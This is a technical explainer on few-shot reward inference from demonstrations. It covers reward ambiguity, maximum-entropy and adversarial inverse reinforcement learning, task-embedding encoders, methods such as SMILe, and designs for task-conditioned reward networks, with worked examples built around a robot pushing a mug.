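# Few-Shot Reward Inference from Demonstrations with Task Embeddings

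## Why a few demonstrations do not fix a reward function

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action according to how good it is for the task. For physical tasks, writing this function can be harder than doing the task. Even putting a peg into a hole from camera images needs a non-trivial reward, as Gleave and Toyer note in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function that accounts for demonstrations of the task. Few-shot methods try to do this with one demonstration or a handful, and they draw the missing information from related tasks.

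The example here is a robot arm that pushes a mug across a table to a goal. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu et al., 2019) uses a simulated version of this task. A state s records where the arm and the mug are, and an action a is a command to the motors. The dynamics P(s′|s,a) give the probability of each next state s′ after the arm takes action a in state s. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward r(s,a) might be minus the distance from the mug to the goal. A trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions in one episode of pushing. Its return is the sum of its rewards, often with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is optimal if no other has a higher expected return.

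A demonstration is a trajectory from a person or trained policy that does the task well. Yu and colleagues, for example, trained expert policies on the true reward, recorded their trajectories, and hid that reward from the learning algorithm. The IRL problem is to use only the demonstrations to find a reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal or close to it.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

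Suppose the demonstrator pushes the mug to the far left corner of the table. A constant reward, the same in every state, fits this demonstration. If all episodes have the same length, every policy earns the same return under that reward, so the demonstrator's policy is optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called this excess of fitting rewards degeneracy. Watching the agent in more environments does not rule out the constant reward. As *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains, an agent whose reward is zero everywhere may behave in any way, including exactly like an agent with a goal.

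A constant reward is at least easy to recognise and throw out. Reward shaping is more awkward. Take any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add its change to the reward:

r̂(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a trajectory, the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only the potential of the first state, which no action can alter, and that of the last, which is usually defined as zero where the episode ends. The best policy therefore stays the same. With the mug, r might reward only arrival at the corner, while r̂ also adds reward for each centimetre of progress and subtracts it for each centimetre lost. Or Φ could depend on the height of the elbow, which has nothing to do with the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, proved that, apart from positive rescaling, adding such differences is the only change guaranteed to preserve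 the best policy without further assumptions about the environment. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a shaped reward can stop producing the right behaviour once the dynamics change.

The mug's final position in the corner is also ambiguous. The demonstrator may have been aiming for that exact spot, for anywhere along the left edge, or for any place far from a laptop on the right. The recorded push is good under all of these rewards, but the best push differs between them if the mug starts somewhere else or the laptop moves. More data would help here, since a second demonstration that ended halfway along the left edge would rule out the exact corner as the goal.

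*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) attributes the ambiguity to the input, which is usually a small, finite set of trajectories. That explains the ambiguity about the mug in the corner, but not the ambiguity from shaping. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, showed that several rewards can remain even with unlimited demonstrations. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) notes that a "feasible set" of rewards remains whether one models the expert as perfectly optimal or as somewhat random. Whether this matters depends on how the reward will be used. If every reward in the set leads to the same optimal policy, as Skalse and colleagues say, any of them will do for training a robot. The damaging differences, which Gleave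 and Toyer single out, change the optimal policy, but perhaps only in states that no demonstration visited, and a single demonstration leaves nearly all states unvisited.

### The maximum-entropy model

To choose among rewards, an algorithm needs a measure of how well each one fits. Most of the methods that follow take theirs from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their model the demonstrator is more likely to produce a trajectory the higher its total reward, and the likelihood grows exponentially:

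p(τ) = (1/Z) · [η(s₁) ∏ₜ P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)] · exp(∑ₜ r(sₜ,aₜ))

In the bracketed dynamics term, η(s₁) is the probability of the starting state, and the product is the probability that the environment responds as it did. The exponential represents the demonstrator's preference. Z, the partition function, is the sum over all possible trajectories (or the integral, if states are continuous) of the other two factors multiplied together. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The model is named after the principle of maximum entropy because, among all the distributions that match the demonstrations on chosen features, Ziebart and colleagues pick the one that adds no further preference. The model allows for imperfect demonstrations by making a clumsy push less probable than a good one, but still possible.

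Fitting the reward means maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations, that is, the average over them of

∑ₜ r(sₜ,aₜ) − log Z

with the dynamics term left out because it does not depend on the reward. The first part rises when the demonstrated trajectories score well. On its own it would be useless, since a reward of a million everywhere would maximise it. log Z supplies the counterweight: it rises whenever any trajectory scores well, so the reward has to favour what the demonstrator did over what the demonstrator could have done.

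Suppose the mug has only three possible trajectories: to the left corner, to the right corner, or nowhere. With deterministic dynamics, a reward of zero everywhere gives each a probability of one third. A reward of 2 for the left corner gives that trajectory a probability of e²/(e² + 2), or about 0.79. If the one demonstration went left, the second reward fits better, so we can discard the constant one. But a reward of 2 for the whole left edge gives the same 0.79, so we can't tell whether the demonstrator was aiming for the corner or the edge. A reward of 10 fits even better, giving a probability of over 0.999. With so little data, the likelihood keeps improving as the reward for the recorded trajectory grows, which is overfitting. The model also doesn't resolve the ambiguity from reward shaping. Fu and colleagues note that maximum entropy addresses the fact that many policies could explain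 a set of demonstrations, but not that many rewards could explain a policy.

Z is easy to compute for three trajectories, but real tasks have too many to add up. With four actions and fifty steps there are 4⁵⁰ action sequences, about 10³⁰, and Z changes whenever the reward does. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing every path by using a recursion that works backwards from the end of the episode, which let them model taxi drivers' routes on a Pittsburgh road map with over 300,000 states. But a road map is discrete and has known dynamics, since a driver who turns left ends up on the street to the left. The mug's position is continuous, and the algorithm has no formula for friction. Yu and colleagues note that Z is intractable in such settings.

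Randomness in the environment causes a separate problem. When the dynamics are random, Ziebart and colleagues' formula is an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer show that maximising the entropy of whole trajectories favours actions with uncertain, possibly risky outcomes. Maximising causal entropy instead avoids this bias because it counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. The two methods are equivalent in deterministic environments.

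### Estimating the partition function with a classifier

Adversarial IRL replaces the sum over all trajectories with samples from a policy that is itself learning. It trains two things against each other. The discriminator is a classifier that looks at a state and an action and estimates the probability that they came from the demonstrator and not from the current policy. In the basic version that Fu and colleagues describe, it has a fixed form:

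D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s))

Here f is the learned reward, usually a neural network, and π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy gives to the action, which the algorithm simply looks up. The loop runs as follows:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its trajectories.
2. Adjust f so that D separates the demonstrations from these recordings.
3. Score the policy's actions with log D − log(1 − D), and improve the policy on that score with any reinforcement learning method.
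4. Repeat until the discriminator can no longer tell the two apart.

Substituting the formula for D into the score in step 3 gives f(s,a) − log π(a|s), which is the learned reward plus a bonus for actions that the policy rarely takes. The policy is therefore trained to maximize the total of f over a trajectory, with an incentive to stay random, and the maximum-entropy model describes the solution to this problem. As the policy improves, its trajectories become better samples for estimating Z.

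Suppose that in some state the demonstrator pushes left with probability 0.8 and the policy with probability 0.2, and that both visit the state equally often. The best discriminator outputs D = 0.8 for a left push, which requires f = log 0.8. The policy's score for pushing left is then log 0.8 − log 0.2, about 1.4, so it learns to push left more often. Once it pushes left with probability 0.8, D is one half and the score is zero, but with the fixed form, f is still log 0.8. A classifier of unrestricted form would contain no information about the task at that point, which is why Fu and colleagues consider the discriminator in generative adversarial imitation learning, an earlier method with a similar loop, unsuitable as a reward.

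That value is still a poor description of the task. It rates an action by how often the expert takes it in this environment and barely reflects where the mug should end up. Fu and colleagues found that such a reward can simply encourage mimicry and fail when the environment changes, and they then split f into a reward and a separate shaping term. More importantly for few-shot inference, the loop makes the maximum-entropy fit computationally practical but does not make up for having only one demonstration.

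### Narrowing the candidates with other tasks

Older methods coped with scarce data by restricting the reward by hand. Ziebart and colleagues defined the reward as a weighted sum of 22 features of a route, such as miles of each road type and numbers of hard left turns, so the demonstrations had to determine only 22 weights. A neural network that takes camera images as input has no such restriction. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) proposes learning the restriction from demonstrations of other tasks. Household robots run different errands, but nearly all involve going to landmarks, avoiding obstacles and keeping a reasonable distance from people. An algorithm that has learned these regularities has far fewer rewards to choose from for a new errand.

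Their experiments also give a rough idea of how many demonstrations count as "few". In a top-down navigation game, each task had its own goal object and two objects to avoid, and the reward network had to work from pixels. Xu and colleagues supplied demonstrations in one layout and then rearranged the objects, so that a reward that had only memorised the path would fail. The baseline methods overfitted with fewer than ten demonstrations, and learning each reward from scratch needed at least twenty to match Xu and colleagues' method.

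The set-up assumes a task distribution, from which tasks are drawn at random. For the mug, each task might be a goal position on the table. In meta-training, the algorithm learns shared parameters from demonstrations of many such tasks. At meta-test, it receives one or a few demonstrations of a new task from the same distribution and infers its reward. If every meta-training task had a single point as its goal, the algorithm infers from a push to the left corner that the corner is the goal, and rules out the readings with the edge and the laptop. It rules them out based only on the earlier tasks, so if the new demonstrator did mean the whole edge, the algorithm would be wrong and probably confident.

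*Generalize and Guide* (2026) divides meta-learning methods for few-shot IRL into two families. Gradient-based methods, such as Xu and colleagues', learn initial weights for the reward function, then adjust them to the new task. Context-based methods keep the weights fixed and describe the task with a vector, the task embedding z. For the mug, z could come to encode the two coordinates of the goal, although nobody specifies this.

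A context-based method learns an encoder q(z|τ), which maps a demonstration to a task embedding or a distribution over embeddings, and a reward network r(s,a,z), which all tasks share and which scores a state and an action differently depending on z. Yu and colleagues aim for the encoder to infer z from a demonstration of a newly sampled task, so that the reward network with this z has the same optimal policies as the true reward. The two rewards need not be equal, because shaping can change a reward without changing its optimal policies. Yu and colleagues assume that the states, actions and dynamics are the same in every task, and their meta-training demonstrations have no task labels. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) uses the same two components for games among very large populations.

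Few-shot imitation learning starts from the same data and can use the same kind of encoder, but it produces only a policy π(a|s,z), which is enough for many purposes. In a simulated maze where a point has to travel around a barrier to a goal, Yu and colleagues' imitation baseline reached an average return of −6.7 on new goals from one demonstration, slightly better than the −7.4 of their own method's policy (the expert scored −5.2). When they moved the barrier to the other side after the demonstration, the policies, including the one from their own method, kept steering towards where the gap had been and scored about −29. A new policy trained in the altered maze on the inferred reward scored −9.0, against −5.4 for an expert. The reward still marked the goal when the old route was blocked, but using it required more reinforcement learning in the new maze, which a copied policy does not need.

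## Encoding demonstrations as a task embedding

An encoder q(z|τ) turns a demonstration into a task embedding, and it is easier to judge one after working out what it ought to output. Suppose for the moment that the reward network is already correct, so that every z stands for a known reward function. The maximum-entropy model then gives the probability of a trajectory under each z. Bayes' rule turns this into the probability of each z given the trajectory, known as the posterior:

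p(z|τ) ∝ p(z) · exp(R_z(τ)) / Z_z

The prior p(z) is the probability of task z before any demonstrations. R_z(τ) is the trajectory's total reward under task z, and Z_z is that task's partition function. The dynamics term cancels because the physics of the table is the same for every goal. If the dynamics differed between tasks, the way the mug slid would also be evidence about the task.

### A posterior over three tasks

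Suppose the mug can go to the left corner, to the right corner or nowhere, and three tasks are equally common. Task A gives a reward of 2 for the left corner, task B gives 2 for every outcome, and task C gives 2 for the right corner. Task B's reward is constant, so it fits every demonstration. The demonstrator pushes the mug to the left corner, and later does so again.

| Task | Reward (left, right, nowhere) | Z | Probability of a left push | Posterior after one push | Posterior after two | After one, without Z |
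|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 0, 0 | 9.39 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| B | 2, 2, 2 | 22.17 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| C | 0, 2, 0 | 9.39 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

With a uniform prior, the posterior after one push is the column of probabilities rescaled to add up to one. A second push multiplies in the same probabilities again, which increases A's lead. Without Z, A and B would tie after any number of left pushes, because a left push earns 2 under both. Z breaks the tie because it is larger for B, where every trajectory is equally good and a left push happens only by chance.

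Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, arrived at this posterior from a different problem. A robot learning many tasks at once wastes a lot of experience when its attempts fail. For example, it may try to put the mug in the right corner but leave it on the left. Hindsight relabelling treats that attempt as practice for a task the robot did accomplish. Earlier methods chose the new label by rules of thumb, such as taking the final state as the goal. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that the best distribution over labels is the maximum-entropy posterior, so relabelling a trajectory is a form of inverse reinforcement learning.

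The older rule is a special case. If the reward is minus infinity for ending anywhere but the goal, and zero otherwise, the final state gets all the probability. A push to the left corner would then have only one interpretation, which rules out the possibilities that the goal was to reach the left edge or to avoid the laptop. This certainty comes from the designer's choice of which rewards to allow, and the demonstration adds only the location.

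They also tested the effect of removing Z. They collected 1,000 demonstrations from a simulated runner, the half-cheetah, at various target speeds, discarded the labels, and added a constant to the reward of one task. Without Z, their algorithm assigned far too many of the demonstrations to that task, and a policy cloned from the relabelled data performed poorly. The version with Z was unaffected, as the formula predicts, because in episodes of equal length the constant multiplies exp(R_z) and Z_z by the same factor.

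Eysenbach and colleagues could do this calculation because they knew the reward function of every candidate task, and they estimated Z by averaging exponentiated returns over a batch of experience. In few-shot reward inference, the candidates are learned and z is usually continuous, so the encoder replaces the calculation with one pass through a network, without computing Z. If we had a thousand labelled demonstrations of each task in the table, about 787 of the A demonstrations would go left, as would 333 for B and 107 for C. A classifier that learned to predict the label from a left push would output 787/1227 for A, the same 0.64 as before. It wouldn't need to compute Z because the frequency of each action in each task's demonstrations already reflects it. Eysenbach and colleagues mention learning such a task sampler as future work.

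The real problem is harder. Yu and colleagues, for instance, have no labels and must learn the reward network at the same time, so they add a mutual-information term to stop that network from ignoring z. But the target is the same, so we can compare encoders by what information each design discards and whether the posterior depends on it.

### What different encoders keep

The simplest design joins all the states and actions into one long list and feeds it to an ordinary network. Yu and colleagues use a fully connected encoder with two layers. This design keeps all the information in the input but makes learning harder. If a state has ten numbers and an action four, a fifty-step push has 700 inputs, each with its own weights, and the network has to learn separately that a mug in the corner means the same at step 30 as at step 45. The encoder also needs an input of fixed length, so demonstrations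 of different lengths have to be padded or cut.

James, Bloesch and Davison (2018) cut their demonstration videos much more drastically in *Task-Embedded Control Networks for Few-Shot Imitation Learning*. They found that the first and last frames were enough for their tasks, which included reaching for a colour and pushing an object to a target. This works when the task is defined by its outcome. Two frames would show that the mug ended in the left corner but not that the arm took a detour around the laptop, so a reward for keeping away from laptops could not be inferred from them.

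A recurrent network processes a trajectory one step at a time, using the same weights and updating a hidden state at each step, so it can handle trajectories of any length. Wang, Merel and colleagues (2017) built the encoder in *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors* from a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the sequence of states both forwards and backwards. They averaged its outputs over time, computed the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian from the average, and drew z from that Gaussian.

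They trained it as a variational autoencoder, so z had to contain enough information to reconstruct the demonstration. One decoder predicted each action from the current state and z, and another predicted the next state. A penalty kept the distribution of z close to a fixed prior. For a simulated arm, they trained 60 policies to reach random targets, then trained the autoencoder on 30 trajectories from each of 50 policies. The arm could then imitate reaches from the ten held-out policies. When they blended the embeddings of two reaches, the arm reached for a point in between, so the embedding had captured the target's location in a usable form without labels.

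However, an autoencoder is trained to reconstruct demonstrations, not to infer their rewards, so nothing in its objective discourages it from encoding details that barely affect the reward. Wang and colleagues trained 60 policies to make a two-legged walker move at set speeds, with a reward that constrained little else, and the policies developed odd individual gaits. The resulting embeddings clustered by speed, but neighbouring embeddings also tended to share a style of movement, even at different speeds. Wang and colleagues treat this variety as a feature, and it is welcome for imitation, but it is a nuisance for reward inference because the gaits were accidents of training that the true reward barely constrained.

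Wang and colleagues then fed z to a discriminator and used the discriminator's score to train a new policy. They describe the result as an unlimited supply of reward functions, each tailored to imitating one trajectory. With this second stage, the walker matched the demonstrated speeds much better than it did under the autoencoder's own policy, and a simulated humanoid fell less often. Adversarial imitation without the embedding blended the gaits. The embedding therefore helped the policy, but a reward tailored to one trajectory is narrower than a reward for the task that the trajectory demonstrates.

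Averaging a recurrent network's outputs gives each moment of the push the same weight. *Complex Skill Acquisition Through Simple Skill Imitation Learning* (2020) replaces the average with an attention layer, which can learn to weight some steps more than others. A transformer also drops the recurrence and lets every step exchange information directly with every other, so it can relate the start of a long demonstration to its end without passing the information through hundreds of intermediate steps. It keeps track of the steps' order only if the designer adds a marker for each position, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length, so a thousand-step episode needs a million per layer. It also tends to need a lot of data, which is a concern when meta-training has only a hundred or so tasks, as in most of Yu and colleagues' experiments.

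### Does the order of the steps matter?

A set encoder goes the other way and discards the order on purpose. It processes each step separately with one small network and then combines the results by an operation, such as a sum, that gives the same answer however the steps are shuffled. That looks like a serious loss, but the logarithm of the posterior suggests otherwise:

log p(z|τ) = log p(z) + ∑ₜ r(sₜ,aₜ,z) − log Z_z + constant

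The demonstration enters only through a sum over its steps, so the order of the steps does not affect the result. If the reward at each step depends only on the current state and action, the maximum-entropy model would not use the order anyway. A reward network that scores one state at a time could not express an order-dependent task such as "left corner first, then right corner" unless the state recorded whether the mug had already visited the left corner. Likewise, rewards that change with time need the time step in the state.

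The best-known set encoder comes from meta-reinforcement learning, where the system has to work out a new task from its own trial and error. *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) introduced PEARL. Its encoder uses a network to map each record (s, a, r, s′) of a state, an action, the reward received and the next state to a Gaussian over z, then multiplies the Gaussians together. *TIMRL* (2025), a method for environments that change over time, presents PEARL as the classical algorithm of its kind.

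When Rakelly and colleagues swapped in a recurrent encoder on a half-cheetah task with varying target speeds, performance was about the same but training was slower. This supports the idea that the encoder can ignore the order of steps. But PEARL's records include the reward, so a single step can reveal that the goal is not at that location. Demonstrations have no rewards, so their steps are informative only through the demonstrator's choices. Many steps carry no information about the goal, since the arm reaches for the mug in the same way whatever the goal is. A good set encoder has to learn to output very wide Gaussians for these steps. Otherwise the product becomes overconfident, because multiplying fifty Gaussians of variance 1 gives one of variance 0.02 whether or not the fifty steps provide separate information.

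### One embedding or a distribution

The encoder from James et al. outputs a single vector, which is a point estimate. The encoders from Yu et al., Rakelly et al. and Wang et al. each output a distribution. In the example with three tasks, a point estimate would give only A and drop the 0.27 probability that the demonstrator had no preference. With a distribution, a designer could train policies on several sampled rewards and check whether they agree, or ask for another demonstration when the spread is wide.

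In practice the difference is often smaller. At meta-test, Yu and colleagues draw one z from the encoder's distribution and train a policy on the reward for that z, so later steps don't use the uncertainty. The Gaussian shape is also limiting. If the evidence makes the left corner (at −1) and the right corner (at +1) equally likely goals for the mug, a Gaussian with the correct mean and variance is centred on the middle of the table, where no demonstrator wanted the mug.

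Rakelly and colleagues did find a large benefit from keeping a distribution. Their robot had to find a hidden goal on a semicircle and received a reward only when it was close. By sampling different values of z, it could test one possible goal for a whole episode and then try another. A version with a point estimate could not solve the task. But that benefit comes from exploration, and an encoder that processes finished demonstrations does not explore. Eysenbach and colleagues' results are a little closer to the present problem. On two reaching tasks with very sparse rewards, only relabelling with the full posterior led to any learning, while relabelling with a single state from the trajectory did not.

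*Meta Reinforcement Learning with Successor Feature Based Context* (2022) suggests that the training signal can matter more than either choice. It compared PEARL's probabilistic encoder with a deterministic one from another method, using as little as 10,000 expert transitions per task. Both had trouble identifying the task, even when the robot only had to run forwards or backwards. Task inference improved when training also pushed the embeddings of different tasks apart. The paper was proposing a third encoder, though, so the two baselines may not have been tuned as carefully as possible. James and colleagues use a similar loss, which pulls a demonstration's vector towards the average for its own task and away from the averages for others. Both losses require knowing which demonstrations belong to the same task, and Yu and colleagues' unlabelled data do not include that information.

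### Combining several demonstrations

Suppose two people demonstrate the same task, and z is a single number, the position of the goal along the table. The encoder outputs a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1 for one demonstration, and mean 3 and variance 0.25 for the other. Averaging the means gives 2, as if both demonstrations were equally clear.

Multiplying the Gaussians weights each mean by its precision, which is one divided by the variance. The precisions are 1 and 4, so the combined mean is (1 × 1 + 4 × 3)/5 = 2.6, and the combined variance is 1/5 = 0.2. The clearer demonstration gets more weight, and the result is more certain than either input. The same thing happened in the discrete case in the table, where the second push raised the probability of A from 0.64 to 0.83.

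If each Gaussian is already a posterior, it includes the prior, so multiplying two of them counts the prior twice. With a prior of mean 0 and variance 4, dividing out the extra copy changes the result to a mean of about 2.74 and a variance of about 0.21. The error is small for two demonstrations, but it grows with their number and pulls the estimate towards whatever was common in meta-training. The product also treats the demonstrations as independent, so it would wrongly count two copies of the same recording as two pieces of evidence.

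Averaging is cruder but robust. James and colleagues average the demonstration vectors and rescale the result to length one. If two demonstrations point in perpendicular directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of about 0.71. The shorter length indicates that the demonstrations disagree, but rescaling the average to (0.71, 0.71) removes this information. Methods that compute the task vector from pretrained features of the visited states also use an average, though for a different reason.

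### SMILe: training the encoder through the discriminator

Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel (2019) put a set encoder into an adversarial loop in *SMILe*, which appeared in the same year as PEARL and Yu and colleagues' method. They objected to Wang and colleagues' approach because a good generative model of whole trajectories takes a lot of computation and is difficult to train, particularly from images. SMILe replaces that model with a discriminator and a policy that both receive the embedding of one or more demonstrations of the current task. The two train against each other as in the single-task adversarial loop, with the same score for the policy.

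Ghasemipour and colleagues train the encoder through the discriminator rather than the policy. The discriminator learns from both the expert's behaviour and the policy's, so errors about the task directly affect its training loss. For example, placing a mug on the right suggests the behaviour is not the expert's only if the demonstration placed it on the left. The policy would have to learn what matters in a demonstration from the discriminator's score, which is a much weaker signal, so it uses the embedding without training the encoder. This also avoids the need for a second encoder, and they report that it made training stable.

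A round of training runs as follows:

1. Sample some meta-training tasks, pick demonstrations for each, and encode them.
2. Run the policy with these embeddings and store its trajectories in a separate buffer for each task.
3. Update the discriminator and the encoder on expert pairs and stored policy pairs from the same tasks.
4. Update the policy on stored transitions, scored by the current discriminator, and leave the encoder alone.
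5. Alternate steps 3 and 4 several times before collecting new trajectories.

The method is off-policy because it learns from stored trajectories produced by earlier versions of the policy. The standard adversarial loop needs fresh trajectories after every update, which is very slow with dozens of tasks. Strictly, old data should be corrected with importance weights, but these are hard to estimate. Ghasemipour and colleagues left them out, as earlier work had, and saw no harm to performance. They also built a state-only variant whose discriminator takes pairs of successive states as input, so it can learn from demonstrations that don't include the expert's actions.

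Their first test used the half-cheetah with target speeds between 0 and 3. The policy had to match a new speed after receiving one to four demonstrations of it. The table gives the average difference between the target and achieved speeds. Its columns differ in how many demonstrations of each training task were available, and all but the last use only every twentieth step of the demonstrations.

| Method | 4 per task | 16 per task | 64 per task | 64 per task, all steps |
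|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.931 | 0.643 | 0.468 | 0.340 |
| SMILe | 0.181 | 0.125 | 0.102 | 0.118 |
| SMILe, states only | 0.186 | 0.113 | 0.121 | 0.138 |
| DAgger | – | – | – | 0.082 |

An error of 0.931 is very poor, since a runner that ignored the demonstrations and always ran at 1.5 would have an average error of 0.75. The cloning baseline used the same encoder and policy design as SMILe, so the architecture cannot explain the gap. DAgger also trains by copying actions, but it beat SMILe with the help of an expert that supplies the right action in the states the learner reaches. Plain cloning fails largely because small errors take the policy into states that no demonstration covered, so its score understates how much task information the embedding could provide.

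The results were similar when a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, had to walk to one of 16 new points on a circle after a single demonstration. Both versions of SMILe came close to most of the targets, but cloning barely approached them.

In another test, the tasks differed in their dynamics. Ghasemipour and colleagues randomised the physical properties of a simulated walker and gave the policy one demonstration by an expert trained for those properties. They scored the result on a scale where 0 is an ordinary policy trained on the unmodified walker and 1 is the expert. SMILe scored 0.71, its state-only variant 0.74, DAgger 0.28 and cloning −0.40. This test goes beyond reward inference, because the dynamics no longer cancel from the posterior and the embedding must encode the body as well as the goal. Such an embedding is useful for control, but mixing the two would make it awkward to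 transfer the reward to a different body.

None of these tests needed more than one demonstration. For the half-cheetah, extra demonstrations at meta-test added very little, presumably because a single run reveals the speed. Ghasemipour and colleagues therefore designed a task that required combining several demonstrations. The ant received two points in a four-dimensional space, one from each side of a hidden dividing plane, and had to walk to one of two targets to indicate which point was on the positive side. Each demonstration showed the correct answer for one pair of points, and the policy received between one and eight demonstrations. The points were part of the ant's state, so every step contained both the pair of points and the direction the expert walked, which suits an encoder that ignores order.

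The ant reached the correct target in 68% of episodes with SMILe, 65% with its state-only variant and 50% with cloning, which is chance, although the cloned ant walked well enough. DAgger achieved 67%, but in 14% of its episodes the ant reached neither target, compared with 2% for SMILe. SMILe's accuracy is modest, but even a perfect encoder would have made mistakes, because a few labelled pairs cannot determine a plane in four dimensions. The result shows that the encoder combined evidence to some extent, but judging how close it came to the posterior would require the accuracy of an ideal classifier given the same demonstrations.

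It is unclear whether SMILe infers a reward. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) groups it with Yu and colleagues' method and says that such algorithms recover both a reward and a policy for each task. However, Ghasemipour and colleagues write that the family of adversarial methods SMILe extends would more accurately be called imitation learning, because these methods "only recover the policy".

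The cautious reading better fits how SMILe works. Its discriminator lacks the fixed form that separates a reward f from the policy's action probabilities. As with generative adversarial imitation learning, the discriminator's score would therefore become uninformative if the policy matched the expert perfectly and the buffer held only the policy's latest behaviour. In practice the buffer also holds behaviour from earlier in training, so some signal would remain, but it would measure how the expert differs from that earlier behaviour.

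Ghasemipour and colleagues evaluated only the policies that SMILe trained and never used its score to train a new one. Yu and colleagues tried this with a related imitation method, Meta-InfoGAIL. In the maze with the moved barrier, a new policy trained on its discriminator's output scored −29.7, far below the −9.0 scored by a policy trained on their own inferred reward. That discriminator did not receive z as an input, whereas SMILe's does, so the test does not directly evaluate SMILe.

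## Conditioning the reward network on the task embedding

The task embedding is useful only if the reward network combines it with the state in a way that can represent the task. The table shows four ways to combine them. W, U and b are learned weights, σ is the nonlinear function applied to each of a layer's outputs, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. φ(s) is a vector of state features.

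| Design | Formula | What z changes |
|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | σ(Ws + Uz + b), then more layers | The point at which each unit switches on |
| Feature-wise scaling | α(z) ⊙ σ(Ws + b) + β(z), then more layers | The strength and sign of each feature |
| Generated weights | σ(W(z)s + b(z)), then more layers | The features themselves |
| Linear form | φ(s)·z | The weight of each feature in the reward |

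### Concatenation and scaling

Concatenation joins the state s and the task embedding z into one input vector. In the first layer, z adds the same amount to a unit's input whatever the state is, which suits tasks defined by a position. If x is the mug's position along the table and z is the goal position, two units are enough for the reward −|x − z|. One outputs max(0, x − z), the other outputs max(0, z − x), and the reward is minus their sum. A network that learned this solution in meta-training would also give the correct reward for goals outside the training set.

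With enough units, a network that concatenates s and z can approximate any continuous reward over a bounded range of both, but training may not find a solution that generalises to new tasks. Yu and colleagues' simulated ant, for example, had only two tasks, walking forwards and walking backwards. Let z be 1 for forwards and −1 for backwards, and let the speed v lie between −1 and 1. The rewards |v + z| − 1 and z·v are identical on both tasks. At z = 0, the first is highest when the ant walks fast in either direction, while the second is zero at every speed. Data from the two training tasks cannot determine which is right, and an encoder that cannot clearly identify the direction may well output a z near 0.

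Concatenation fails if the reward network is linear. The reward is then w·s + u·z, and u·z is the same for every state, so every task has the same best policy when episodes have equal length. Fu and colleagues used a linear reward term in their continuous control experiments. This worked for one task at a time, but appending z would not extend it to many tasks. Yu and colleagues used a network with two layers of 32 units.

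Feature-wise scaling (often called FiLM) uses a small network to turn z into a multiplier α and an offset β for each feature. Suppose the features measure closeness to the left edge, closeness to the laptop and the height of the arm. For a task of pushing the mug left and away from the laptop, α could keep the first feature, flip the sign of the second and set the third to zero. This makes new combinations of familiar features easy to represent. But W and b are the same in every task, so if the scaled features go straight into a final sum, the reward cannot depend on anything the shared features leave out. If another nonlinear layer follows the scaling, β can shift thresholds as concatenation does, and FiLM and concatenation then differ more in which rewards they learn easily than in which they can represent.

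### Generated weights

A hypernetwork, which generates another network's weights, can give each task its own features by computing the first layer's weights W(z) and biases b(z) from the task embedding z. Concatenation is the special case in which W(z) is constant and b(z) = Uz + b. But for a state of ten numbers and a first layer of 32 units, the hypernetwork has to output 352 numbers per task and learn how each depends on z. With about a hundred meta-training tasks, little prevents those numbers from varying erratically from task to task.

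*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) generates only the first layer. It uses one encoder for the goal and another for the dynamics, such as friction or a weakened joint. Each encoder turns the current state into a feature vector. The reward is the sum of the two vectors' dot products with the expert's average features at the same stage of the task. The environment supplies the labels for the goal, dynamics and stage, so the method does not infer z from a demonstration.

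Gui and colleagues tested pairings of goals and dynamics that had each occurred in training, but never together. On four simulated robots, policies trained on the reward achieved between 0.93 and 0.97 of the expert's return. When they replaced the two encoders with one, this fraction fell from 0.93 to 0.27 on the ant and from 0.95 to 0.59 on the half-cheetah. The drop supports separating goals from dynamics, but it does not show that generated weights are better than concatenation, because only the separation changed. The method also needed some data from the new pairing, usually a fifth of the states in one expert trajectory. Without any such data, the fraction was 0.04 on the half-cheetah.

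### The linear form

A linear reward φ(s)·z can express any weighted sum of its features and nothing else. If φ contains only the mug's two coordinates, the reward always has a maximum at the edge of the table, so it cannot single out a goal in the middle. Adding the squared length of the position p solves this, because for a goal g

−|p − g|² = −|p|² + 2g·p − |g|²

The squared-distance reward −|p − g|² is the dot product of a feature vector and z. The features are |p|², the two coordinates of p and the constant 1, and the matching entries of z are −1, 2g₁, 2g₂ and −|g|². The ordinary distance reward −|p − g| can't be written this way for every possible goal, because it has a sharp peak at the goal and no finite list of features can produce such a peak at all of them.

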